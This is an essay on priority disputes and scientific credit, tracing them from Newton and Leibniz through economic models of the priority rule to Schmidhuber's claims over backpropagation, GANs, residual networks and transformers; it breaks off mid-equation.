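# Priority Disputes and Credit Norms in Fast-Moving AI Research

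## What priority is and how AI research gets published

In science, priority is the status of having made a discovery first. It matters because scientists follow the priority rule, which gives all or most of the credit for a discovery to whoever made it public first. Credit is recognition from other researchers, in the form of citations, prizes, jobs, funding, and theorems or methods named after their discoverers. The smallest unit of credit is a citation, which is a reference in one paper to an earlier paper it draws on. Researchers say someone has been "scooped" when a rival publishes the same or nearly the same result first.

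The first person to discover something is not always the first to make it public. A researcher may leave a finding unpublished for twenty years while someone else discovers and publishes it. Many of the bitterest disputes in the history of science arose this way. Artificial intelligence research has inherited the priority rule and the disputes, but it has much faster ways of making results public.

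### Why Merton thought the quarrels expressed a norm

The standard account of these disputes comes from "Priorities in Scientific Discovery", the American sociologist Robert Merton's 1957 presidential address to the American Sociological Society. Merton collected cases from three centuries to find out what drove the disputes. He thought vanity was a poor explanation, because some of the people who fought over priority were modest in everything else. He learned more from the behaviour of bystanders. Friends, pupils and compatriots often took up a quarrel while the discoverer stayed quiet, and they wrote with moral indignation even though they had no discovery of their own at stake. Since people feel indignant when somebody breaks a rule, Merton concluded that the disputes had to involve one.

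He traced it to what science is for. Science exists to extend knowledge, so scientists prize originality. But a scientist who publishes a result gives it away, since anyone may then use it without asking or paying. All the discoverer keeps is the acknowledgement that the result was theirs, and a colleague who withholds that acknowledgement looks like a thief. The historian of mathematics Niccolò Guicciardini (2017), in *The Newton–Leibniz Calculus Controversy, 1708–1730*, restates Merton's point as one about intellectual property: scientists accept its norms as moral obligations. (Whether the rule also serves the public is a separate question.)

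Scientists also feel that they should be above such things, and Merton took their discomfort as further evidence. In June 1858, for example, Alfred Russel Wallace sent Darwin a sketch of natural selection that closely matched Darwin's own unpublished theory. Darwin lamented to the geologist Charles Lyell that his originality was gone, and he was ashamed of minding.

Vanity may still play a part in priority disputes. A norm that rewards originality gives vain people something to be vain about, and a bystander can have his own motives. But the norm explains better than vanity alone why disputants argue with dates and documents in front of their colleagues, much as they would in court.

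### How discoverers dated their claims

Anyone who claims to have been first needs a date that other people will believe. In the seventeenth century, when scientific journals were new, announcing a finding early revealed it to rivals, but a discoverer who waited might lose credit for it.

In the 17th century, some scientists used anagrams to claim priority for a discovery while keeping the details from competitors. In 1610 Galileo sent Johannes Kepler and others the string "smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras". Mental Floss' *How A Misinterpreted Anagram Predicted The Moons of Mars* explains that it unscrambles to a Latin sentence meaning that the highest planet is threefold. The highest planet was Saturn, the outermost then known, and Galileo had seen its rings without recognising them. Christiaan Huygens worked out what they were, published his finding as an anagram in March 1656, and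 gave the solution only in 1659. In 1676 Robert Hooke announced his law of springs as an alphabetical list of the letters in "ut tensio, sic vis", meaning that the force is proportional to the stretch. The physicist Chad Orzel defends Hooke against the charge of unusual deviousness because such puzzles were fairly common at the time.

An anagram is weak proof of an earlier discovery, though, because its letters can spell more than one sentence. Kepler rearranged Galileo's into a line of bad Latin about two moons of Mars. If Galileo had been less honest, he could have waited for later observations and then chosen a solution that matched them.

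A sealed note left with an academy removed that freedom. Edgardo Carosella and Pierre Buser, writing in Pour la Science (2013), describe how the practice grew up at the French Academy of Sciences. In March 1697 the Marquis de l'Hôpital left a sealed packet with the Academy's secretary. It held his solution to a problem that Johann Bernoulli had set as a public challenge, to find the curve down which a body falls fastest from one point to another. He opened it himself four weeks later and read the solution aloud. In 1701 Bernoulli deposited a packet of his own, answering a problem from his brother Jakob, with instructions to keep it shut until Jakob's solutions had appeared. Neither brother could then accuse the other of copying. (Johann's answer turned out to be wrong.)

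The Academy formalized the procedure in 1735 and had received more than 18,000 notes by 2012. It still receives about fifty a year, according to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*. Depositors have asked for only a small fraction of the notes to be returned or opened. Carosella and Buser's explanation is that a note was useful only if a rival claimed priority before the depositor had published. Louis Pasteur's last note fits that explanation. On 20 July 1869 he read an Austrian team's new paper on a silkworm disease he had been studying. Six days later he deposited a hurried point-by-point rebuttal, writing that he wanted to prevent any debate about priority. No debate followed, he published the same conclusions the next year, and the note stayed sealed until 1988.

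A sealed note proves when a claim was written, but not that it is true, and it earns its author no credit while it stays closed. The physicist René Blondlot presented fourteen papers to the Academy in 1903 and 1904 on "N rays", which do not exist, and lodged a sealed note with a very similar title before four of them. In July 1894 William Ramsay deposited the first statement that air contains an unknown element, later named argon. Jeannin (2005) reports that the packet remained unknown until June 2004. Ramsay lost little by this, because he and Lord Rayleigh proved the point publicly within a year. Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, deposited a notebook on the equations of random motion in February 1940 and died a few months later. When the Academy opened it in 2000, mathematicians recognised him as a forerunner of a theory that had been named after Kiyosi Itô for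 decades.

Journals changed how researchers claimed a discovery by letting them do so through disclosing it. Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society in London, started the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665. A letter to Oldenburg already had much of the standing of a published article, and the Society recorded when communications arrived or when a member read them to a meeting. The *Transactions* came to print these dates beside the papers so that authors did not lose priority because of printing delays.

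### Newton against Leibniz

Isaac Newton had access to all of these devices but used them badly. He worked out his method of series and fluxions in the mid-1660s. (A fluxion is the rate at which a flowing quantity changes, roughly what is now called a derivative.) He showed parts of the method to correspondents, as was customary, but did not print it. He wrote a full treatise in 1671, but it wasn't published until 1736, nine years after his death.

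Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz began serious mathematical study in Paris in 1672. MacTutor's *Gottfried Wilhelm von Leibniz*, a biography in the University of St Andrews' archive of mathematical history, dates his first use of the integral sign to a manuscript of 21 November 1675. He published his differential calculus in 1684, with the *d* notation that students still learn, and a paper on the integral calculus in 1686. Newton had discovered calculus about ten years before Leibniz, but Leibniz published well before him.

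In October 1676 Newton wrote to Leibniz, through Oldenburg, and hid his central claim in an anagram. It decodes to a Latin sentence about finding fluxions from an equation between flowing quantities, and the reverse. The Irish Times' *Discovering methods to cleverly conceal* says that plain words would have given Newton an unanswerable case, since the letter passed through a third party's hands. Plain words would have proved the date of his claim, but the decoded sentence only names a problem he could solve. He would have had to disclose his method to establish priority for it.

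Other people began the open quarrel between Newton and Leibniz. Nicolas Fatio de Duillier, a Swiss mathematician, accused Leibniz of plagiarism in 1699. In 1708 John Keill, a Scottish mathematician at Oxford, wrote in the *Philosophical Transactions* that Newton had discovered the arithmetic of fluxions first and that Leibniz had published it later, "having changed the name and the symbolism". Guicciardini finds that Keill had many reasons of his own to attack Leibniz, unlike the disinterested bystanders Merton described. Keill's teacher, David Gregory, had published a faulty derivation of the curve of a hanging chain, and Leibniz had used the error in an anonymous review to argue that Newton's method was inferior. Keill also belonged to a circle of Tories who disliked the coming Hanoverian succession, and Leibniz served the house of Hanover. The indignation of bystanders is therefore weaker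 evidence for a norm than Merton supposed. Still, Keill chose to accuse Leibniz of theft, and the accusation could hurt Leibniz only because readers across Europe thought such theft wrong.

Leibniz was a fellow of the Royal Society and asked it to protect him. The Society appointed a committee on 6 March 1712, which Newton, the Society's president, secretly guided. Manuscripts show that he was the principal author of its published report, the *Commercium Epistolicum*. He wrote the preface, chose the extracts from the letters and added what Guicciardini calls "highly tendentious" footnotes. He later reviewed the book anonymously. The committee never asked Leibniz for his side, as MacTutor notes. The catalogue entry for the three-page manuscript of 1712, *Report of the committee of the Royall Society*, says it was read on 24 April 1722, which is surely a slip for 24 April 1712, seven weeks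 after the committee was appointed.

The committee declared Newton the "first inventor" and said his method and Leibniz's differed only in name and notation. It also strongly suggested that Leibniz had learned enough from letters and from his visits to London in 1673 and 1676 to pass the calculus off as his own.

Historians now agree with the committee that Newton came first but reject its other conclusions. Leibniz's private papers show that he reached the calculus independently. He did copy extracts from one of Newton's unpublished tracts, most likely in London in October 1676, but by then he had been using his own notation for almost a year. According to Guicciardini, most historians no longer credit any single person with discovering the calculus, and they describe the two methods as different formalisms with different basic concepts. The two sides were also not claiming quite the same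 thing, since Newton, in the *Commercium*, treated the rules for finding fluxions as largely the common property of earlier mathematicians and based his claim to superiority on integration by infinite series.

### One AI paper, from deadline to citation

Unlike most other scientists, who use journals, AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. They usually make a paper public before any reviewer has approved it. One example is "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words", in which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google described the Vision Transformer, a neural network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

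The three largest machine-learning conferences each take submissions once a year, ICLR usually around September, ICML around January and NeurIPS around May. Dosovitskiy and colleagues submitted to ICLR, whose deadline fell on 2 October 2020. ICLR runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a website that hosts the submissions, the reviews and the authors' replies. The review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. ICLR lets anybody read the anonymized submissions during review, whereas NeurIPS keeps its own closed until it has made its decisions.

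Within days, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, recommended the anonymous paper on Twitter. Readers immediately guessed that it came from Google, because its experiments used a collection of 300 million images that only Google had. A Twitter thread like this takes about an hour to write and reaches most of its readers in a day or two.

On 22 October the authors posted the paper under their own names on arXiv, a repository founded by the physicist Paul Ginsparg in 1991. A paper made public before peer review is called a preprint. arXiv's moderators check that a paper is on topic and looks like research, but they do not referee it. They now also enforce tighter limits on submissions. A paper submitted by early afternoon, New York time, on a weekday normally appears the same evening, but it can be delayed for days or weeks if a moderator has concerns. Most machine-learning conferences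 allow authors to post preprints during review, so a reviewer can usually find out who wrote an anonymous submission with one search.

Google's blog post followed on 3 December. Many companies now release the preprint, the post and the thread on the same day, and some publish only the post. The company decides when the post appears, and no outside referee reads it first.

If the result is a theorem, the release may include a proof written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker in which people or AI systems write mathematics as code. Lean accepts the proof only if the theorem, as stated in the file, follows from the definitions and axioms. It does not check whether the formal statement captures what its author meant or who had the idea first.

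Meanwhile, ICLR's reviewers posted their reports in November, and the authors had about two weeks to respond and revise. The conference accepted the paper on 12 January 2021, a little over three months after the deadline, and the authors presented it at the meeting in May. The timetable has barely changed since. For ICLR 2026, the deadline was in late September 2025, decisions came in late January, and the meeting was in late April. Most submissions are rejected, and their authors often submit to the next conference, which adds about four months each time.

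A paper can be cited before it is accepted. On 23 December 2020, three weeks before the Vision Transformer paper was accepted, researchers at Facebook posted a preprint that cited its arXiv version and trained the same kind of network on far less data. First citations often appear within weeks. Large citation counts take years to build up, and the Vision Transformer paper now has tens of thousands of citations. Formal honours take even longer. NeurIPS gives its Test of Time award to papers about ten years old.

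Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier, Andreas Loukas and Martin Jaggi had tried the idea before Dosovitskiy and colleagues. Their network, presented at ICLR 2020, applied the same mechanism to patches of two pixels by two. The Google authors named it as the closest earlier work and said theirs differed in using larger patches, which made bigger images practical, and in training on far more data. Google's paper received nearly all the citations.

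## Why science rewards whoever is first

Merton explained why scientists feel obliged to credit the first discoverer, but not how doing so benefits anyone else. He accepted that crediting the right person adds nothing to knowledge itself. He thought science as an institution would suffer if it often credited the wrong person, but he did not make clear how. Economists and philosophers have since tried to explain this by asking how the priority rule influences what scientists do.

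### Paying for work that nobody can supervise

Dasgupta and David (1994) give the best-known economic explanation for why science rewards whoever is first in *Toward a new economics of science*. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) restate the reasoning step by step in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*.

Anyone can use a published theorem, so society gains little if a second mathematician proves it. On this view, there is little reason to reward the second proof.

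A researcher's effort is also hard to measure. If a university paid for effort, a mathematician could do nothing all year and claim that she had tried and failed to solve a problem, and nobody could show otherwise. Other researchers can check a published result and judge how much it matters, so the reward has to depend on results.

Tennis tournaments pay the runner-up, and science could in principle do the same. But once the winner of a scientific race has published, the losers can read the answer. A rival who announces the same result a month later may have been close to finishing, or may have copied it, and colleagues often cannot tell which. (They sometimes can. Barba Navaretti and colleagues quote the biologist Peter Medawar, who was almost certain that Linus Pauling would soon have found the structure of DNA if Watson and Crick had not.)

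A prize for the first discoverer gives researchers a reason to work hard and to publish, since they can't collect it until they make the result public. A researcher with half a result may still withhold it in case a rival completes it.

If scientists were paid only for being first, most could not make a living. Universities therefore pay them a salary, largely for teaching, and add promotions, grants and awards for discoveries. The economist Kenneth Arrow called it "something of a lucky accident" that teaching and research go together so well.

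This argument supports paying for results and paying more to whoever gets there first. It doesn't settle how much more.

### Four researchers and two approaches

The philosophers' argument concerns how researchers divide themselves among approaches to a problem. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous calculations showing that no plausible force could move a continent. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off with them, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

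Researchers who care only about finding the truth may all choose whichever approach looks most likely to work. Kitcher imagines a community of high-minded chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They all use X-rays, the more promising method, and never succeed because only building models would have worked. Chemists who wanted a prize would have spread out more between the two methods, since a prize is easier to win with a method fewer people are using.

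Suppose four researchers can each choose between approach A and approach B. A has a 0.50 chance of success with one person working on it, 0.65 with two, 0.72 with three and 0.75 with four. The figures for B are 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.48. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is *a* + *b* − *ab*, where *a* and *b* are their separate chances. If the people on a successful approach share the credit equally, each person's expected credit is the approach's chance of success divided by the number of people on it.

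| People on A | People on B | Chance of a solution | Expected credit, each person on A | Expected credit, each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.19 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.48 | – | 0.12 |

The best split is three people on A and one on B, because a fourth person on A would add only 0.03 to A's chance of success, while the first person on B raises B's chance from zero to 0.30.

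The researchers will reach this split without anyone directing them. When all four are on A, each expects 0.19 of the credit, and any of them could get 0.30 by moving to B. After one has moved, nobody gains by switching again. Another person leaving A would drop from 0.24 to 0.20, and the person on B would drop from 0.30 to 0.19 by going back. The group ends up at the same split wherever it starts. With two on each approach, for example, someone on B gains by joining A.

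Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, developed this idea into a defence of the priority rule. He treats any system of scientific rewards as a way to allocate resources among research programmes, and argues that the priority rule does this especially well in some situations. His version of the rule gives credit only to whoever is first.

The result in the example, though, depends on Kitcher's assumption, in calculating expected credit, that the two methods cannot both succeed. Here they can, and under a strict priority rule the slower one then earns nothing. If each is equally likely to finish first, the lone researcher on B expects 0.30 × (1 − 0.72/2), or 0.192, barely more than the 0.1875 available on A. If A finishes first in more than about 52% of the cases where both succeed, the researcher on B does better by joining A. All four then work on A, and the chance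 of a solution falls back to 0.75. So a strict priority rule can remove the variety of methods it is supposed to create. Barba Navaretti and colleagues cite a 1987 paper by Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, which similarly concludes that competing research teams tend to choose projects that are too similar.

Kitcher found that self-interest can also fail when an approach has almost no chance until several people are working on it, because nobody gains by being the first to switch. His remedy is a laboratory head who can switch and take the graduate students along.

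Everyone in the example also knows the odds, whereas real researchers have to guess them. Kitcher defends this as an ordinary idealization. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised both his model and Strevens's. Their alternative, outlined on the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* page, represents possible approaches as a landscape, and scientists learn the value of each approach only by exploring.

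### What the runner-up gets

Many economic models assume that the loser of a scientific race gets nothing. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tested this assumption in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Each protein has one correct shape, so two teams working on the same protein are after the same result.

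Journals require these teams to deposit their structures before publication in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps each deposit confidential until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein looked for cases in which rival teams had each deposited a structure of the same or a very similar protein before the other's became public. They found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. They counted the team whose structure came out first as the winner. Because the Protein Data Bank eventually releases every deposit, they could also see projects that the losing team never published.

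In one race, two teams sought the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein. A team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure a week before Leiden and released it in June 2013, two months before Leiden. After five years, Irvine's paper in *Science* had 52 citations and Leiden's in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* had 39.

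Hill and Stein found that scooped papers received 21% fewer citations over five years than the winners, which gives the loser 44% of the pair's total. Losing teams were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish at all, but about 20% less likely to publish in one of the ten leading journals. Most of the citation gap is explained by the journal. When both papers were published, the loser had 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer after adjusting for the journal each appeared in.

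The length of the delay also matters. Papers released within a month of each other did equally well, while those about eight months behind had roughly half the winner's citations. Some teams may have chosen to delay, so the difference may not all be a penalty for being late.

Scooped scientists also received 20% fewer citations to their other work over the next five years, and those near the start of their careers received 34% fewer.

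About 28% of the winning teams came from universities ranked in the world's top 50, compared with 22% of the losing teams. But when Hill and Stein adjusted for differences like this, the estimated citation penalty for losing only fell from about 25% to 21%.

The study may still understate how much credit the winner gets. Citations are only one kind of credit, and a prize committee or a textbook may name only the first discoverer. The losing teams also had a dated deposit showing that they had finished before they could see the winner's structure. A sealed note at the French Academy served the same purpose. Researchers in most fields have no such evidence, so their colleagues may be less willing to credit them when they finish second.

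Scientists expect being scooped to be far more likely and more damaging than it usually is. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when the actual figure was about 3%. They also expected a scooped paper to get 59% fewer citations than its rival. The survey described an unusually promising project, but even in the most comparable races, the chance of being scooped was only 8% and the scooped paper got about 14% fewer citations. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not".

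For the economic argument, these beliefs matter more than the true figures because researchers decide how hard to race based on what they expect. The actual split would be better for variety. If the runner-up in the four-person example received 44% of the credit, the researcher on B would stay on B unless A finished first in more than about 67% of the cases where both succeeded, rather than 52%.

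### What a second result adds

The premise that a second discovery adds little holds only if the first one is right. Suppose a field tests 100 ideas, of which 10 are true. Its experiments confirm 8 of the true ideas and wrongly confirm 5% of the 90 false ones, or about 4.5. Only about 64% of the confirmed ideas are then true. If a second, equally reliable and independent experiment also confirms an idea, the probability that it is true rises to about 97%, yet the second team gets no credit under a strict priority rule.

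Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that Kitcher and Strevens, in defending the priority rule, rely on strong assumptions about whether findings will replicate, and that the rule "systematically discourages replication". The rule may also encourage researchers to rush, which makes checking more valuable. Romero's objection has less force in mathematics. Once a proof checker has accepted a theorem, a second proof adds little certainty, though it may introduce a useful method.

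Second papers also often contain something new, in part because being scooped leads some teams to do extra work. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that were scooped after collecting their data but before depositing a structure. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped later, and they were more likely to include several structures in one paper and to write about what the protein does.

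Some journals have changed their policies in response. In 2018, *PLOS Biology* announced that it would consider papers confirming or extending a recently published study. Its editors compared a scooped team to the second party to climb Everest. A policy like this can reward replication and still leave the first team with an advantage.

### Whether the reward is fair

Strevens thinks it plainly fair to reward scientists in proportion to what they contribute to society. But in 1968 Merton described how eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel that says whoever has will be given more.

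Hill and Stein found the effect in the races they studied. They divided teams into higher and lower reputation by the number of citations predicted from their publication records and universities. The winner received about 55% of the citations when the two teams had similar reputations, 65% when a high-reputation team beat a low-reputation one, and only 46%, less than the losing team, when the low-reputation team won. Quality does not seem to explain this, since the two groups' structures scored about equally on two standard measures. Hill and Stein suggest that busy editors and readers use reputation as a guide to quality.

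These figures show an unfair division of credit, but not a weaker incentive to win. Against a high-reputation rival, a low-reputation team gets 46% of the credit if it wins and 35% if it loses. The high-reputation team gets 65% if it wins and 54% if it loses, so each team gains 11 percentage points by coming first.

Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, show how unequal credit could arise even if nobody judged scientists by reputation. Credit for most discoveries spreads without a central body, as individual scientists hear about a result, associate it with a name and pass both on. In 1935, for example, Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but few physicists noticed her work. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, when more physicists were ready to listen, and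 he got the credit.

Rubin and Schneider simulated networks of 100 scientists in which newcomers prefer to connect with people who already have many connections. Two scientists make the same discovery, and everyone else credits whichever one they hear about first. A discoverer wins the credit if at least two thirds of the network credits them. Older members usually win, because news of their work travels faster.

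Rubin and Schneider then added a group that had been rare when the field's older members joined. In contests between the two groups, members of the established group won 42% of the time, lost 17%, and tied the rest. When newcomers from the underrepresented group eventually made up half the field, the disadvantage soon disappeared. When they levelled off at 10% and scientists strongly preferred to connect with people from their own group, the disadvantage could last indefinitely.

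The same model casts doubt on whether the priority rule spreads researchers well across research programmes. When the simulated scientists considered their chances of being credited as well as the chance of making a discovery, the network quickly moved away from the best division between two programmes. The model is simplified, so it can't show how large the effect is in any real field. Hill and Stein's figures are better evidence that reputation affects credit, although they come from only one field.

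### When companies compete

In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, Dasgupta and David (1985) distinguish scientists, who add to a public stock of knowledge, from technologists, who seek private income from it. The distinction does not depend on the subject or on who funds the work. Barba Navaretti and colleagues count a secret military laboratory as technology even though taxpayers fund it.

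Companies have different reasons than scientists do for wanting to be first. A customer may choose the second product on the market because it is cheaper or works better. Barba Navaretti and colleagues point out that commercial rewards typically go to whoever finds a profitable use for a scientific principle, even if someone else discovered it.

Publishing also costs a company more than it costs a university, because competitors can use the result to take its customers. The company has to weigh that loss against gains in reputation, recruits and investors' confidence. Sometimes it can get much of the benefit without giving away the method. A demonstration or a test score may persuade customers and investors, and a patent can advertise know-how that the company has not disclosed.

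Even announcing that something works, without explaining how, can help competitors. By the end of 1947, when Bell Laboratories made the first transistor, perhaps 25 other organisations could have built one if they had known it was possible. Its inventors, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, had an interest in publishing quickly to establish priority, but the company wanted time to understand the device well enough to patent it. It filed its first application in February 1948 and kept the discovery secret for about seven months in all, until just before Bardeen and Brattain's paper appeared.

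Public and commercial researchers can also compete for the same result. During the race to sequence the human genome, a publicly funded consortium released its data freely while the company Celera sold access to its database. *Science vs. Profit in Research*, a study of that race, argues that the two systems need to coexist in some areas.

AI companies combine scientific and commercial rewards. Their researchers want citations and a reputation they can take to another employer, while the companies want sales and investment. When a company publishes a full paper, the researchers get scientific credit and everyone else can use the method. If it publishes only a product announcement, it may still persuade investors that it was first, but other researchers have much less to check or build on.

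## When two results count as the same discovery

Someone who claims to have made a discovery before another person assumes that both found the same thing. Even Newton and Leibniz did not quite do so, since their versions of calculus rested on different concepts. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn counted twelve scientists who had each grasped an essential part of the conservation of energy between about 1830 and 1850, mostly without knowing of one another. He found that hardly any two of them had said the same thing. Some had measured how much heat a given amount of work produces, while others believed on philosophical grounds that all of nature's forces were one.

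### Four tests

Two results can count as the same discovery if they share a central idea, such as training two neural networks against each other. A stricter test is whether renaming the symbols or fixing a constant turns one set of equations into the other. A third test is whether both parties demonstrated the method doing the same job. Researchers also often credit whichever version later work drew on.

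The four tests can lead to different winners. In 1831 Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, described natural selection in the appendix to a book about timber for warships, but almost nobody noticed. Darwin reached the idea independently and wrote an essay on it in 1844, which he left unpublished. When Wallace's sketch of the idea reached him in June 1858, Darwin's friends Charles Lyell and Joseph Hooker arranged a joint announcement. On 1 July the Linnean Society in London heard extracts from Darwin's essay, part of his 1857 letter to the American botanist Asa Gray, and Wallace's paper. The older documents established when Darwin had the idea, and they were printed alongside Wallace's paper. Wallace was in the Malay Archipelago, and nobody had asked for his consent. He later said he was pleased, and he titled his own 1889 book on the subject *Darwinism*.

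Their theories weren't identical. Darwin argued from what breeders do with pigeons and cattle, while Wallace thought domestic animals a poor guide to wild ones. When Matthew complained in 1860, Darwin publicly agreed that Matthew had anticipated him by many years. So Matthew published the idea first, Darwin and Wallace announced it together, and Darwin supplied the mass of evidence, in *On the Origin of Species*, that made biologists take it seriously. (There was no mathematics to compare.)

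### What the later party knew

An independent discovery is one that somebody makes without drawing on anyone else's version. If an earlier version was already public, the independent discovery is a rediscovery. Unacknowledged borrowing means using earlier work without citing it, perhaps through carelessness. Plagiarism means knowingly presenting somebody else's work as one's own.

These categories depend on what the later party knew, so similarity alone can't show which one applies. Letters, drafts, code or witnesses are needed to establish that. Cases where two teams asked the same AI model the same question are even harder to classify, because neither team copied the other but their ideas may share a source. Some people use "plagiarism" more broadly. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the German computer scientist who has pursued more of these disputes than anyone else in AI, holds that it can be unintentional.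 He also holds that a rediscoverer who learns of the earlier work must credit it from then on. The second view is easier to accept, because authors can't plead ignorance once they know of the earlier work.

### Backpropagation

Schmidhuber co-invented the long short-term memory, for years the leading neural network for speech and language. His general complaint is that AI researchers credit the people who popularized a method instead of those who invented it. He has made this complaint in papers, in talks and, through 2025 and 2026, in a series of notes with titles beginning "Who invented".

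Backpropagation is his longest-running case. Training a neural network involves finding how a small change in each of its weights, or adjustable numbers, would change the network's error. Testing a million weights one at a time would take about a million runs. Backpropagation finds all million answers with about as much computation as a few runs. It starts from the error and works backwards using the chain rule of calculus, reusing what it computed for each layer to calculate the layer before.

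Control theorists derived the basics of backpropagation in the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient general method in his 1970 master's thesis, which was written in Finnish and included computer code. He wanted to track how rounding errors build up in a calculation, and *Who invented backpropagation?* concedes that he described the method "albeit without reference to NNs" (neural networks). Paul Werbos discussed neural networks in his 1974 thesis and published an application to them in 1982. The psychologist David Rumelhart worked the method out again in 1982. In 1986, he, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* that a network trained this way forms useful internal representations of its data, such as the generations in a family tree.

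Schmidhuber objects that the 1986 paper cited none of the inventors. In his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, a response to a later review by Hinton and two colleagues, he adds that computers had become 10,000 times faster per dollar since the 1960s, so in his view the famous demonstration owed a good deal to timing.

Hinton agrees with much of this. Cai and Yuan (2020) report in *Who Invented Backpropagation?* that he says he did not invent the method and that the press has given him too much credit. He says Rumelhart found it independently, after people in other fields, and that the three authors did not know that history in 1986. Hinton claims only to have shown clearly that it could learn interesting representations, which made it popular. So the two men disagree less about dates than about which test should decide. Linnainmaa's claim rests on the mathematics, Werbos's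 on the application to neural networks, and the 1986 authors' on the demonstration that most researchers learned from. Liu, in *backstory of backpropagation*, gives Linnainmaa "priority but no paternity" and Werbos both, because neural network researchers took up Werbos's version.

### Curiosity and generative adversarial networks

In 1990 Schmidhuber described a pair of networks for exploring an environment. A controller chooses actions and a world model predicts the results. The model learns to reduce its prediction error, while the controller is rewarded for increasing that error, which drives it towards situations the model can't yet predict.

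Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in Montreal introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator estimates the probability *D*(*x*) that a picture *x* is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the average of log *D*(*x*) over real pictures plus the average of log(1 − *D*(*x*)) over generated ones. Training also adjusts the generator to lower the same total.

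Schmidhuber calls the GAN a special case of his curiosity system, in which the environment returns 1 if the controller's output belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise. The discriminator is then the world model, and the generator is rewarded when the model predicts wrongly. These parts match, but a GAN's discriminator must also train on real pictures that the generator did not make, because otherwise it could label every picture "fake" and never be wrong.

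Schmidhuber also cites his 1991 work on predictability minimisation. An encoder turns each input into a code of several numbers, and a predictor for each number tries to guess it from the others. The encoder learns to defeat the predictors, so the numbers come to carry separate information. Goodfellow and his co-authors responded in the 2014 GAN paper that competition between the networks is the only training criterion in their method, whereas in Schmidhuber's it only keeps the encoder's units independent while they do some other task. A GAN also passes one network's entire output to the other as input. They also said that predictability minimisation was not a minimax game, in which one side maximises exactly what the other minimises. Schmidhuber published a correction of this last claim in 2020, and he seems to be right about it.

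Jürgen Schmidhuber first had the broad idea of two networks with opposed objectives. Goodfellow and his colleagues made it generate convincing samples, and the wave of image generators that followed built on their version. Goodfellow has said that he thought of it during an argument in a Montreal pub and had it working that night. If so, his work was a rediscovery of the idea and a new use for it.

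### Highway networks and residual networks

Very deep networks used to be hard to train because the error signal fades as it passes back through the layers. If every layer multiplies it by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it is left after a hundred layers. One remedy is to add a layer's input to its output, which gives the signal a path along which it doesn't shrink. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier traces this to the June 1991 thesis of Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter, who analysed the fading and proposed connections with a fixed weight of 1.0.

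Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber published highway networks in May 2015. Each layer computes

*y* = *T*(*x*)·*H*(*x*) + (1 − *T*(*x*))·*x*,

where *H* is the layer's ordinary calculation and *T* is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set. In December Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published residual networks, in which *y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*.

Schmidhuber describes a residual network as a highway network with its gates open. This is true of the general highway equation, which has one gate on *H*(*x*) and another on *x*. Setting both to 1 gives the residual formula. In the version above, though, the two gates add up to 1, so they can't both be 1, and no setting gives exactly *F*(*x*) + *x*.

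He and his co-authors cited highway networks as concurrent work. They pointed out that a highway gate has parameters and can close, while their own shortcut always stays open. They added that nobody had shown highway networks gaining accuracy beyond a hundred layers. Schmidhuber replies that work published seven months earlier is not concurrent. But the difference in the equations did matter. Residual networks of up to 152 layers won the main image-recognition contest of 2015. When He's team put highway-style gates into a 110-layer network the next year, its error rate on a standard test was 8.7%, against 6.6% with plain shortcuts. Highway networks therefore have a strong claim to the idea, while residual networks have a strong claim to the simpler formula and the better demonstration.

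### Fast weights and transformers

The likeness Schmidhuber sees between his 1991 work and the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, is closer than it sounds. A transformer computes three lists of numbers for each word, called its key, value and query. It scores how well the current word's query matches each earlier word's key by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It then uses these scores as weights in a sum of the values.

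The 1991 system, a fast weight programmer, consists of two networks. Synced (2021) explains that most networks keep their weights fixed after training, whereas here a slow network, trained by backpropagation, goes on changing the weights of a fast one to suit the input. It does so by multiplying two patterns, in effect a key **k** and a value **v**, and adding the result to the fast network's table of weights, *W*. Feeding a query **q** to the fast network then gives

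*W***q** = Σ **v**ᵢ(**k**ᵢ·**q**),

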